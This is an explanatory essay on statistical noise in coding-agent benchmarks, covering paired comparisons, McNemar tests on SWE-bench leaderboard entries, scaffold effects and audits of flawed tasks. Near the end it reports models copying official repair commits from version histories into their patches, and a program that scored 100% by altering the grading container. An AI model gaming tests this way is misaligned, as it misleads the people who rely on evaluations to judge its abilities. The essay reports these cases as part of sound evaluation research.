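Take two models like the one in the first example, each with σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.05, on the same 100 tasks. If the covariance is 0.14, then σ_d² is 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.28, or 0.02, while the run noise adds up to 0.10. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

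| Runs of each model | Score of one model | Difference, different tasks | Difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 3.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

Five runs narrow the interval for one model's score by about a tenth and the interval for the paired difference by more than two fifths. The difference benefits more because pairing removes most of the task-sampling noise, so most of the remaining noise is run noise, which repetition can reduce. Zhou and colleagues' result and Wang's can therefore both be true of the same models on the same benchmark.

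A table on *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the website that accompanies Wang's paper, shows both results for 150 models from training experiments on SWE-bench Verified. The typical standard error of one model's score was 2.2 points, of which task sampling alone accounted for 1.8, so unlimited runs could narrow the interval by only 18%. The standard error of a paired difference was 1.9 points with one run, but task sampling alone accounted for 0.22, so unlimited runs could narrow that interval by 88%.

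On HumanEval, Wang calculated how far apart two models that solve about half of the 164 problems must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, run noise averaged away | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, run noise averaged away | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

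Pairing or averaging alone reduces the required difference from 11 points to 8, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing alone doesn't remove the run noise, and averaging alone doesn't remove the differences in task difficulty.

### A training experiment on SWE-bench Verified

Wang also applied the two methods to a training experiment. Researchers trained two versions of a model from the same starting point and tested both on SWE-bench Verified as training went on. Version B scored higher at every step shown, but every test used the same 500 tasks, so the steady lead can't show whether B would also score higher on other tasks.

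An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. In a paired analysis with one attempt per task, B led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and the lead grew to 3.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a lead that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

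The variance formula predicts almost exactly this improvement. Wang estimates that the standard error from run noise was about six times that from task sampling. Averaging five results should then reduce the total standard error by a factor of 2.1, which would turn a lead of 1.7 standard errors into one of 3.6. However, the five checkpoints were slightly different models, so the result is better evidence about the two training methods than about any single checkpoint.

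### When pairing helps less

The two versions in the training experiment were closely related, and nearly the same tasks were hard for both. Models from different companies have less in common. Zhou and colleagues' bootstrap was already paired, since each sample used the same problems for every model, but it still could not separate 12 neighbours in the ranking after five runs.

In one of the pairs that they did separate, DeepSeek-V3.2 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.1 points and stayed ahead in 97.9% of the draws, which implies a standard error of about 3.5 points. Run noise alone would give a standard error of only about 1.4 points after five runs. Most of the rest must come from problems that suited one model better than the other, and unlimited runs would still leave a standard error of about 3 points. For pairs like this one, adding problems would reduce the error more than adding runs.

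The balance between task-sampling noise and run noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about what short programs do, Wang found that task-sampling noise dominated paired comparisons at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise dominated at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which is close to the lower temperature. Run noise can also increase when a model reasons before answering. In Wang's results table *model CRUXEval output T0.2*, it contributed 0.34 points to the standard error of GPT-4's score when the model answered directly and 0.70 when it reasoned step by step first.

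The budget rule also works for paired comparisons, with σ_d² replacing σ_b² and the two models' combined run noise replacing μ_w. Each run now takes one attempt by each model, so 2 × c_g replaces c_g. If a new problem costs as much as 75 attempts, the example with 0.02 and 0.10 gives about 14 runs of each model, compared with 5 for measuring one model alone. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where the two kinds of noise were similar in size, the best number would be about 6 or 7. Evaluators can run both models two or three times in a pilot to find out which case applies.

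### Reading a comparison that reports one run

Many published comparisons report only one total per model, from a single run. Wang found that on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). For models that solve about 75% of 500 tasks, this is 1.9 points, so a lead has to exceed about 3.8 points to be significant. The rule is approximate, applies only to one attempt per task, and doesn't account for the similarity between SWE-bench tasks from the same project.

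Miller gives a more exact calculation for evaluators who also publish the correlation between two models' results on individual tasks:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If each score has a standard error of 2.2 points and the correlation is 0.6, the difference has a standard error of 2.0 points. A reader who didn't know the correlation would have to assume independence and use 3.1 points. A lead of 5 points would be significant with the smaller standard error but not with the larger one.

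### What a higher average can hide

With enough runs, even a very small difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true/false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. One run of each could not reliably show which is better, since the difference in their scores would have a standard error of about 7 points. Thousands of runs would establish the 1-point lead, but few users would notice it. If each model answered every question many times and gave its most frequent answer, both would score 100%.

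The model with the higher average can be the less useful one. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each task on any run, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. B scores 50% on pass@1 and A scores 10%, and more runs make that result more certain. But if a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution, as in some mathematical proofs, A will eventually solve every task, while B will still solve only half.

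## Case: the top thirty entries of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

Most announcements of new models give only total scores, so nobody outside the company can make a paired comparison. The maintainers of the SWE-bench leaderboard, however, publish the verdict on every task for every entry. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these records to test whether the ranks reflect real differences. They ran no models themselves. On 30 July 2026 they downloaded 254 entries from four versions of the benchmark, including 134 for SWE-bench Verified.

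Each entry is one run of a model in a particular scaffold. The top two entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks (79.2%), and the thirtieth solved 352 (70.4%), a difference of 44 tasks, or 8.8 percentage points.

### Which tasks can separate two agents

Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails can make their scores differ. The two leaders both solved 378 of the 500 tasks and both failed 86. Their comparison therefore depends on the other 36, and they tied because each solved 18 of them.

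For a larger group of agents, Liu and colleagues define the benchmark's effective size as the number of tasks that at least one agent solves and at least one fails.

| Entries compared | Solved by all | Solved by none | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |

For all 134 entries, the effective size is 468. It is smaller for the top entries partly because fewer agents have fewer chances to disagree, and partly because the leading agents solve largely the same tasks. Among entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the stronger of two agents typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If their successes were unrelated, the figure would be about 77%.

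Differences in difficulty explain much of this overlap. When OpenAI's reviewers screened the tasks in 2024, they estimated how long each repair would take a person. Of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten solved, they rated 49% at under 15 minutes and none at over four hours. Of the 51 that none solved, they rated a third at over an hour. They rated about seven of those 51 (14%) at under 15 minutes, and defects in the tasks may explain some of these failures.

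### The exact McNemar test

McNemar's test compares two agents using only their disagreements. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first agent solved, c the number that only the second solved, and n = b + c. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, equally likely to favour either of them. The p-value is the probability that n tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed verdicts. If b is larger than c:

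p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ

The sum is the probability that the second agent wins c or fewer of the disagreements, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in its favour. Statisticians call this version exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation.

Between adjacent entries in the top thirty, the median gap was one task, and the median number of tasks that only one of the two solved was 61. In a pair with both of these values, one entry solved 31 of those tasks and the other solved the remaining 30. This is the most even split possible, so p is 1 and the test gives no evidence of a difference.

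For p to fall below 0.05 with 61 disagreements, the split has to reach 39 to 22:

| Split of 61 disagreements | Lead in tasks | Lead in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 30 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 38 to 23 | 15 | 3.0 | 0.072 |
| 39 to 22 | 17 | 3.4 | 0.040 |

An agent would therefore need to beat such a rival by 17 tasks, but the top eight entries are within 14 tasks of each other.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often the exact test would wrongly find a difference in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs of observations. The average was 2%, below the 5% the test allows. They recommend the less cautious mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from p. For a split of 38 to 23 this gives 0.056, which is still above 0.05, so the required lead remains 17 tasks.

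### None of 29 neighbours

Liu and colleagues applied the exact test to all 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty and could not separate any of them. The smallest p-value was 0.545. Entries two to five places apart were no easier to separate. They then repeated the test on the other versions of the benchmark:

| Version | Tasks | Entries compared | Best minus worst score | Neighbours separated |
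|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 0 of 11 |
| Test (the full benchmark) | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

The result for the full benchmark shows that the test can detect differences when they are large enough. Neighbouring entries on that version had a median gap of 42 tasks. But it has both more tasks and a much wider range of scores, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

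Two leaderboards for general language tests separate their entries better. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found 11 of 40 pairs unresolved on one and 4 of 9 on the other. It used a stricter standard, requiring a lead of 2.8 standard errors, whereas all 29 pairs on Verified fell short of even 1.96.

Removing the tasks that all the leading agents solve or all fail would not help distinguish neighbouring entries. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty solved, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points and three pairs of neighbours swapped places. McNemar's test still found no significant difference between any neighbours, because it already ignores tasks on which two agents agree.

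Adding similar tasks would help, but very slowly. If a benchmark grows k times larger and the disagreements keep their proportions, the gap grows k times but its standard error only √k times. The gap becomes significant when:

k ≥ 1.96² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

For a pair with 54 disagreements and a gap of two tasks, k is 52, so about 26,000 tasks would be needed. If the disagreements split 60 to 40 instead, about 900 tasks would be enough. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend judging new tasks by how much they add to such one-sided disagreements. This needs care, since keeping tasks because a particular agent won them would create the lead that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

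### Unresolved does not mean equal

The median pair differs by 0.2 points, with a standard error of √61/500, or 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +3.3 points, so either agent could be better by almost 3 points. To show that two agents are equally good for practical purposes, evaluators would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 1 point, and find that the whole interval lies within it. Liu and colleagues don't set a margin or claim that the agents are equal.

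More runs might separate some pairs of agents. In the ten-run study, Devstral-2's scores in nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies that two of its runs would disagree on about 60 of the 500 tasks, close to the 61 on which neighbours in the top thirty disagreed. Much of the disagreement between neighbours could be run noise, which repetition would reduce, although the leading agents may be steadier than Devstral-2. With one run per entry, Liu and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference between two agents would remain if both ran again.

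### Correcting for 435 comparisons

Liu and colleagues also compared all 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2) of entries in the top thirty and found p below 0.05 in 194 of them. Some of these could be false positives. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive for up to 5% of pairs of equally good agents, so comparing thirty such agents could still produce about 22 false positives.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 435 pairs, p would have to be below 0.05/435, or about 0.0001. Liu and colleagues used Holm's method, a slightly less strict procedure:

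1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/435. If it is below that threshold, count the pair as separated.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/434, the one after that with 0.05/433, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and count that pair and all later ones as unresolved.

Both methods limit to 5% the chance of wrongly finding a difference in even one of the 435 pairs. After Holm's correction, 41 of the 194 differences were still significant. For two entries whose results differ on 61 tasks, the lead needed for significance rises from 17 tasks to 31, or 6.2 percentage points. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, so many of the 153 pairs that lost significance may well differ.

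A reader who picks the most impressive lead from the whole table needs to correct for multiple comparisons, but a company that has already narrowed its choice to two agents does not, because it makes only one comparison. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) draws the same distinction in a separate analysis of the 134 entries. Huang gave each of the 12 software projects equal weight and compared the 45 pairs within the top ten. Taken one at a time, only five pairs met his standard for a stable lead, which includes a margin of at least 2 points. With intervals wide enough to cover all 45 pairs at once, no pair differed significantly. Weighting the projects equally also moved the third entry into first place.

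### Tiers instead of ranks

Some researchers suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks, where a tier is a group of entries that the benchmark can't clearly separate. Liu and colleagues started with the top entry and added the next ones until McNemar's test separated one from the leader. That entry started a new tier. This gave three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or two tiers of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction.

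Two entries with nearly identical scores can fall in different tiers. The last entry in the first tier solved 382 tasks and the first entry in the second tier solved 378. The test can't separate these two, but it does separate the entry with 378 from the leader. This can happen because two entries that the test can't separate from a third may still be separable from each other.

Other methods produce different boundaries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranked 173 entries from the leaderboard many times on random samples of its tasks, then grouped entries whose ranges of plausible ranks overlapped. The leading tier had 13 entries when each range contained 80% of an entry's simulated ranks, and 29 when it contained 99%.

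### Why the winner's score is too high

Comparing many entries also makes the winning score too high on average, because an agent is more likely to finish first if the tasks happened to suit it. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

To estimate the error, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked the agents on each draw. They measured how far each draw's winner scored above its own result on all 500 tasks, then scaled the average down to the size of the full benchmark. They estimated an error of 0.9 points for the two leaders, which would lower their scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

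The researchers also tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing a winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.4 points without the correction, and the average error fell to 0.7 points with it. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, not for the bias from submitting the best of several runs.

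### One model in nine scaffolds

Each score on the leaderboard measures a model and a scaffold together, though many people read it as a ranking of models alone. The two leading entries both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and another entry with the same model in a simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, tied for fifth.

The scaffold is a confounder because it varies along with the model and also affects the score. Liu and colleagues found nine scaffolds used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The scores ranged from 168 to 317 tasks solved, a difference of 29.8 percentage points, more than three times the range of the top thirty. The median range was 15.6 points across models used with at least two scaffolds, and 12.0 points across scaffolds used with at least two models.

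Part of this variation would appear even if nobody changed the scaffold. Teams had submitted results more than once for five combinations of model and scaffold. The best and worst entries for each combination differed by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks, with a median of 27, or 5.4 points. The three smallest differences are within the 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between the best and worst of ten identical runs. The largest is far outside that range and comes from EPAM, which scored 198, 277 and 314 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at different dates, probably because its developers improved the scaffold in between.

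These comparisons are observational because teams chose their own models and scaffolds. A team that put more work into its scaffold may also have adjusted it to suit one model. Only 61 of the 134 entries named their model clearly enough for the analysis. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula that adds one number for the scaffold and one for the model, and it explained 98.9% of the variation in 20 average scores. The formula had 16 adjustable numbers for those 20 scores, which makes the close fit less impressive.

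A fixed adjustment for each scaffold wouldn't solve the problem either, since a scaffold can help one model more than another. EPAM's scaffold solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. EPAM's scaffold and a third one, Agentless, ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues tested nine such interactions between scaffold and model, and six remained significant after Holm's correction.

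### Experiments that hold one of them fixed

Controlled experiments confirm that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested three models in the same seven scaffolds. The nanobot scaffold scored 10.3 points below the best one with Qwen 3.6-flash, but only 2.1 points below with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Training can strengthen this dependence. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

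Researchers disagree about whether the scaffold matters more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often does when the models are similarly strong. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. But a narrow range was likely, because all six were leading models.

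*What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an opposite result from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where one model's scores varied by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds and twelve models' scores varied by up to 16.8 points in one scaffold. Twelve scores will usually span a wider range than five, so this comparison isn't fair either. The design also doesn't allow an estimate of how much of the 4.9 points is run noise.

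For someone choosing a model, it matters more whether the models keep their order when the scaffold changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well the order held on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. The paper recommends testing models in several scaffolds to compare the models themselves, and in the scaffold that people will use if the aim is to choose a working system.

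### The leaderboard since 2025

The SWE-bench website now opens the Verified leaderboard on a view called Bash Only, in which every model works in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. This removes differences between scaffolds, but a model that suits mini-SWE-agent still has an advantage. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold altered scores on Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

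Even a single scaffold changes over time. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable. Version 1 ran models at temperature zero where possible, while version 2 leaves the temperature at its default and passes commands to the computer differently. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores rose significantly in February 2026 when Epoch upgraded its own scaffold, test environments and token limits.

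The entries that Liu and colleagues analysed end in 2025, and newer models score much higher. In April 2026, a co-creator of SWE-bench, posting on Hacker News as ofirpress, put the top score on Verified at 93.9%, more than 70 tasks above the two leaders in the analysis. Verified has 500 tasks, and 1.96 × √500 is about 44, so a lead of that size would be significant however many verdicts differed. The top agents of 2025 were too close to rank, but agents as a group kept improving.

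## Case: audits of the tests and gold patches in SWE-bench

McNemar's test and the standard error both assume that every verdict on a leaderboard is correct. Neither can detect a false rejection, where a task's tests fail a correct solution, or a false acceptance, where they pass an incorrect one.

Both problems existed before today's coding agents. In 2023, the EvalPlus project ran model-generated programs on about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval provides. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed, and some of HumanEval's hand-written reference solutions were also wrong. Adding tests can catch incorrect solutions that the existing tests accept, but it doesn't help when those tests reject correct ones.

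### How one developer's choices become rules

A developer who fixes a bug in an open-source project normally adds tests for the fix. These tests can refer to function names and printed messages from the developer's own code, which does no harm within the project because the code and its tests arrive together. SWE-bench, however, uses the tests to grade models that have seen neither the fix nor the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

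In the task pylint-4551, a user requests that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python classes also read type hints, which are notes in the code that give the types of values. The developers' pull request added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it, but the task description never mentions that name. If a model builds the same feature with a differently named function, Python can't load the test file, so every test in it fails even if the feature works. OpenAI calls tests like these narrow, because they enforce details of one implementation.

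OpenAI calls tests "wide" when they check for more than the task describes. In SymPy, a mathematics library, the function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ = a mod p by finding numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. One pull request fixed three reported problems with this function. The task sympy-18199 describes only one of them, a missing solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

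A test can be even stricter and require the author's exact wording. In scikit-learn-14520, a task from the original SWE-bench, a user points out that a machine-learning library ignores a setting called `copy`. Making the setting work could fix this, but the developers decided to phase it out. Their test checks for the exact text of their warning message, including the version in which the setting would disappear. They had settled that text in a discussion the model can't see. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

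A gold answer can be used as a grading rule even without tests. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu criticises Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, for its "tasteful solve" category. To qualify, a solution must, among other conditions, be less than twice as long as the reference solution, so the length limit depends on how concisely one programmer wrote the reference.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

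OpenAI had tried to remove unfair tasks in 2024, when it created SWE-bench Verified. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's serious objection was enough to exclude a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other problems, OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks and had about 540 left to choose from.

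This rule removes some sound tasks to increase confidence in the rest. If each of the three developers wrongly objected to 5% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would exclude about 14% of them.

Many flawed tasks got through anyway. For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every defect they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

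| Result of the review | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious defects | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious defect found | 40.6% | 56 |

OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that a strong model, o3, had trouble with, so the 59% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks accept at least one patch, but they may still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found tests accepting wrong patches in 26 of the 500 tasks.

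### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Along with that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Five months later it audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

This time an automated filter examined the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish truly vague descriptions from ones a programmer could clarify by reading nearby files. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

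Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each flagged task. They first formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch, and only then looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and sorted most of the defects into four categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the description doesn't specify.
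- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The first two are the narrow and wide tests of the earlier audit under new names. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which presents a benchmark of long programming projects, calls both instruction–verifier mismatch. The new name for wide tests places the fault in the description, but changing either the description or the tests would repair the task. The SymPy task, for example, would be fair if its description covered all three problems or its tests covered only one.

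The engineers and the agents often assigned different fault categories to the same task, although their categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to choose several categories. The two groups differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers labelled the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30).

The true share of broken tasks could be higher or lower than 30%. The other 445 tasks got no closer review, so any defects the filter missed were not counted. But the engineers saw only tasks that already looked suspicious. Mixing in some sound tasks would have shown how often they call a sound task broken. Zhang and colleagues cite release notes for a second version of SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale AI published in September 2026.

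### How a model can pass a broken task

By the time of the second audit, the top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score this high is possible even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because models can still pass many broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken tasks.

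Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, and they account for some of the 105. But even if the model passed all 69 tasks whose main problem was low test coverage, that leaves at least 36 of the 105. In most of those, its patch had to meet unstated requirements. A model can sometimes infer these from the project's conventions, or guess them.

A model may also have learned an unstated requirement in training, because the projects and their fixes are public. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of the tasks, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1, and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

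OpenAI then tested systematically for such memorization. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task and let it question another model for 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. One judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed. When it revealed a lot, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code in astropy-13236 word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, reproduced the new text pattern from its gold patch. OpenAI published individual examples like these, which show that the models had seen these tasks but not how much the exposure raised their scores.

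Flawed tasks could contribute a lot to scores on SWE-bench Verified. The top score of 93.9% means that the model solved about 470 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks remain without the 82 flawed ones, so the model passed at least 50 flawed tasks.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

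### How grading errors shrink a lead

Grading errors distort comparisons even when they affect every model equally. Let p be the share of a model's patches that are really correct, a the false rejection rate (the share of correct patches that fail) and b the false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect patches that pass). The model's score is then:

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b)

If a and b are the same for models A and B, subtracting one score from the other removes the first b:

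q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B)(1 − a − b)

The measured gap is therefore smaller than the true one by the factor 1 − a − b.

The start-up Datacurve estimated the error rates of SWE-bench Pro's tests when it released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. (DeepSWE is unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview.) Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

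If these are a and b, the factor is 1 − 0.24 − 0.085 = 0.675. If model A really solves 60% of the tasks and model B 50%, they score 49.0% and 42.25%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to a measured gap of 6.75.

The real effect is probably larger, because the two percentages don't seem to be a and b. VentureBeat also gives an overall error rate of 32%. If 24% of the correct patches and 8.5% of the wrong ones got the wrong verdict, the overall rate would lie between those two figures. But 24% and 8.5% add up to 32.5%, so they are probably shares of all attempts. The summary on Datacurve's website gives 25% false negatives and 8% false positives, which add up to 33%.

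On that reading, a is 0.24/p and b is 0.085/(1 − p), and the factor becomes:

1 − 0.24/p − 0.085/(1 − p)

This factor is largest when p is about 0.63, where it equals 0.39. A true gap of 10 points would then shrink to at most 3.9 points. If the noise stays the same, detecting the smaller gap takes 2.2 times as many tasks with a factor of 0.675 and 6.6 times as many with a factor of 0.39.

Datacurve's rates are uncertain. Its 900 attempts on SWE-bench Pro cover only 30 tasks, and flawed tests tend to give the same wrong result on every attempt at a task. In the worst case, where each task's tests are wrong on every attempt or on none, an estimate of 24% has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. The judge can also be wrong. If it is too lenient, it will call some bad patches correct and count the tests' rejections of them as false. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in showing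 that its benchmark is better.

A single pair of error rates also doesn't account for where the errors occur. Leading models solve mostly the same easy tasks and differ on the hard ones, where OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks. Suppose two models both solve the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. Of the 138 hard tasks, one model correctly solves 70% and the other 50%, so the true gap is 27.6 tasks, or 5.5 points. If neither can pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the gap on the other 56 is only 11.2 tasks, or 2.2 points, which is a 59% reduction even though only 16% of all the tasks are flawed.

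### When the errors favour one model

Equal error rates shrink a gap, and as long as a + b is less than 1, the better model stays ahead on average. Unequal rates can put the worse model ahead. Suppose that model A really solves 60% of the tasks and model B 55%, but B saw many of the gold patches in training and tends to choose the names that the tests expect. Only 10% of its correct patches fail, compared with 24% of A's, and both models have a false acceptance rate of 8.5%:

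- Model A scores 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.085 = 49.0%.
- Model B scores 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.085 = 53.3%.

Model B scores 4.3 points higher than Model A, although A is actually 5 points better. More runs or more tasks of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that had memorized what the tests require in half of the 82 flawed tasks could pass 41 more tasks. That would add 8.2 points to its score, which is nearly the whole range of scores among the top thirty entries on the 2025 leaderboard.

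Datacurve found that some companies' models copied official repairs clearly more often than others, while OpenAI's examples don't show whether one company's models benefit more than another's. The containers for SWE-bench Pro held each project's full version history, including the commit with the official repair. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved this commit and pasted it into their own patches in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. Copied patches made up about 25% of the passes by Opus 4.6 and 18% of those by Opus 4.7. Gemini models copied the commit in about 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

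Most of these patches would pass any test, however well written, because they copy the developers' own repair. They are false acceptances because they don't show that the model can repair bugs. Copying occurred in 12% of attempts, so it could have added up to 12 percentage points to a score, though the models would have solved some of those tasks anyway. The size of the advantage is uncertain because only about 90 attempts per model were reviewed, and 12% of that is about 11 attempts. DeepSWE avoids the problem by including only the pre-repair version of the code.

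Zhang and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a program that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could alter, and accepted the output without verifying it.

### Terminal-Bench before and after repairs

The best evidence on whether flawed tasks change a ranking comes from Terminal-Bench, whose developers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores rose, and the largest gain Terminal-Bench reports was 12.1 points, for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

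Spearman's formula shows how much movement this allows. If d is the number of places an agent moves and n is the number of agents, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 19 and ρ = 0.958, the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, the same total as if twelve agents had each moved two places. So the repairs left strong agents near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but they could have reordered many closely ranked agents, and buyers usually choose between such agents. Some of the changes may also be run noise, since the agents had to attempt the repaired tasks again.

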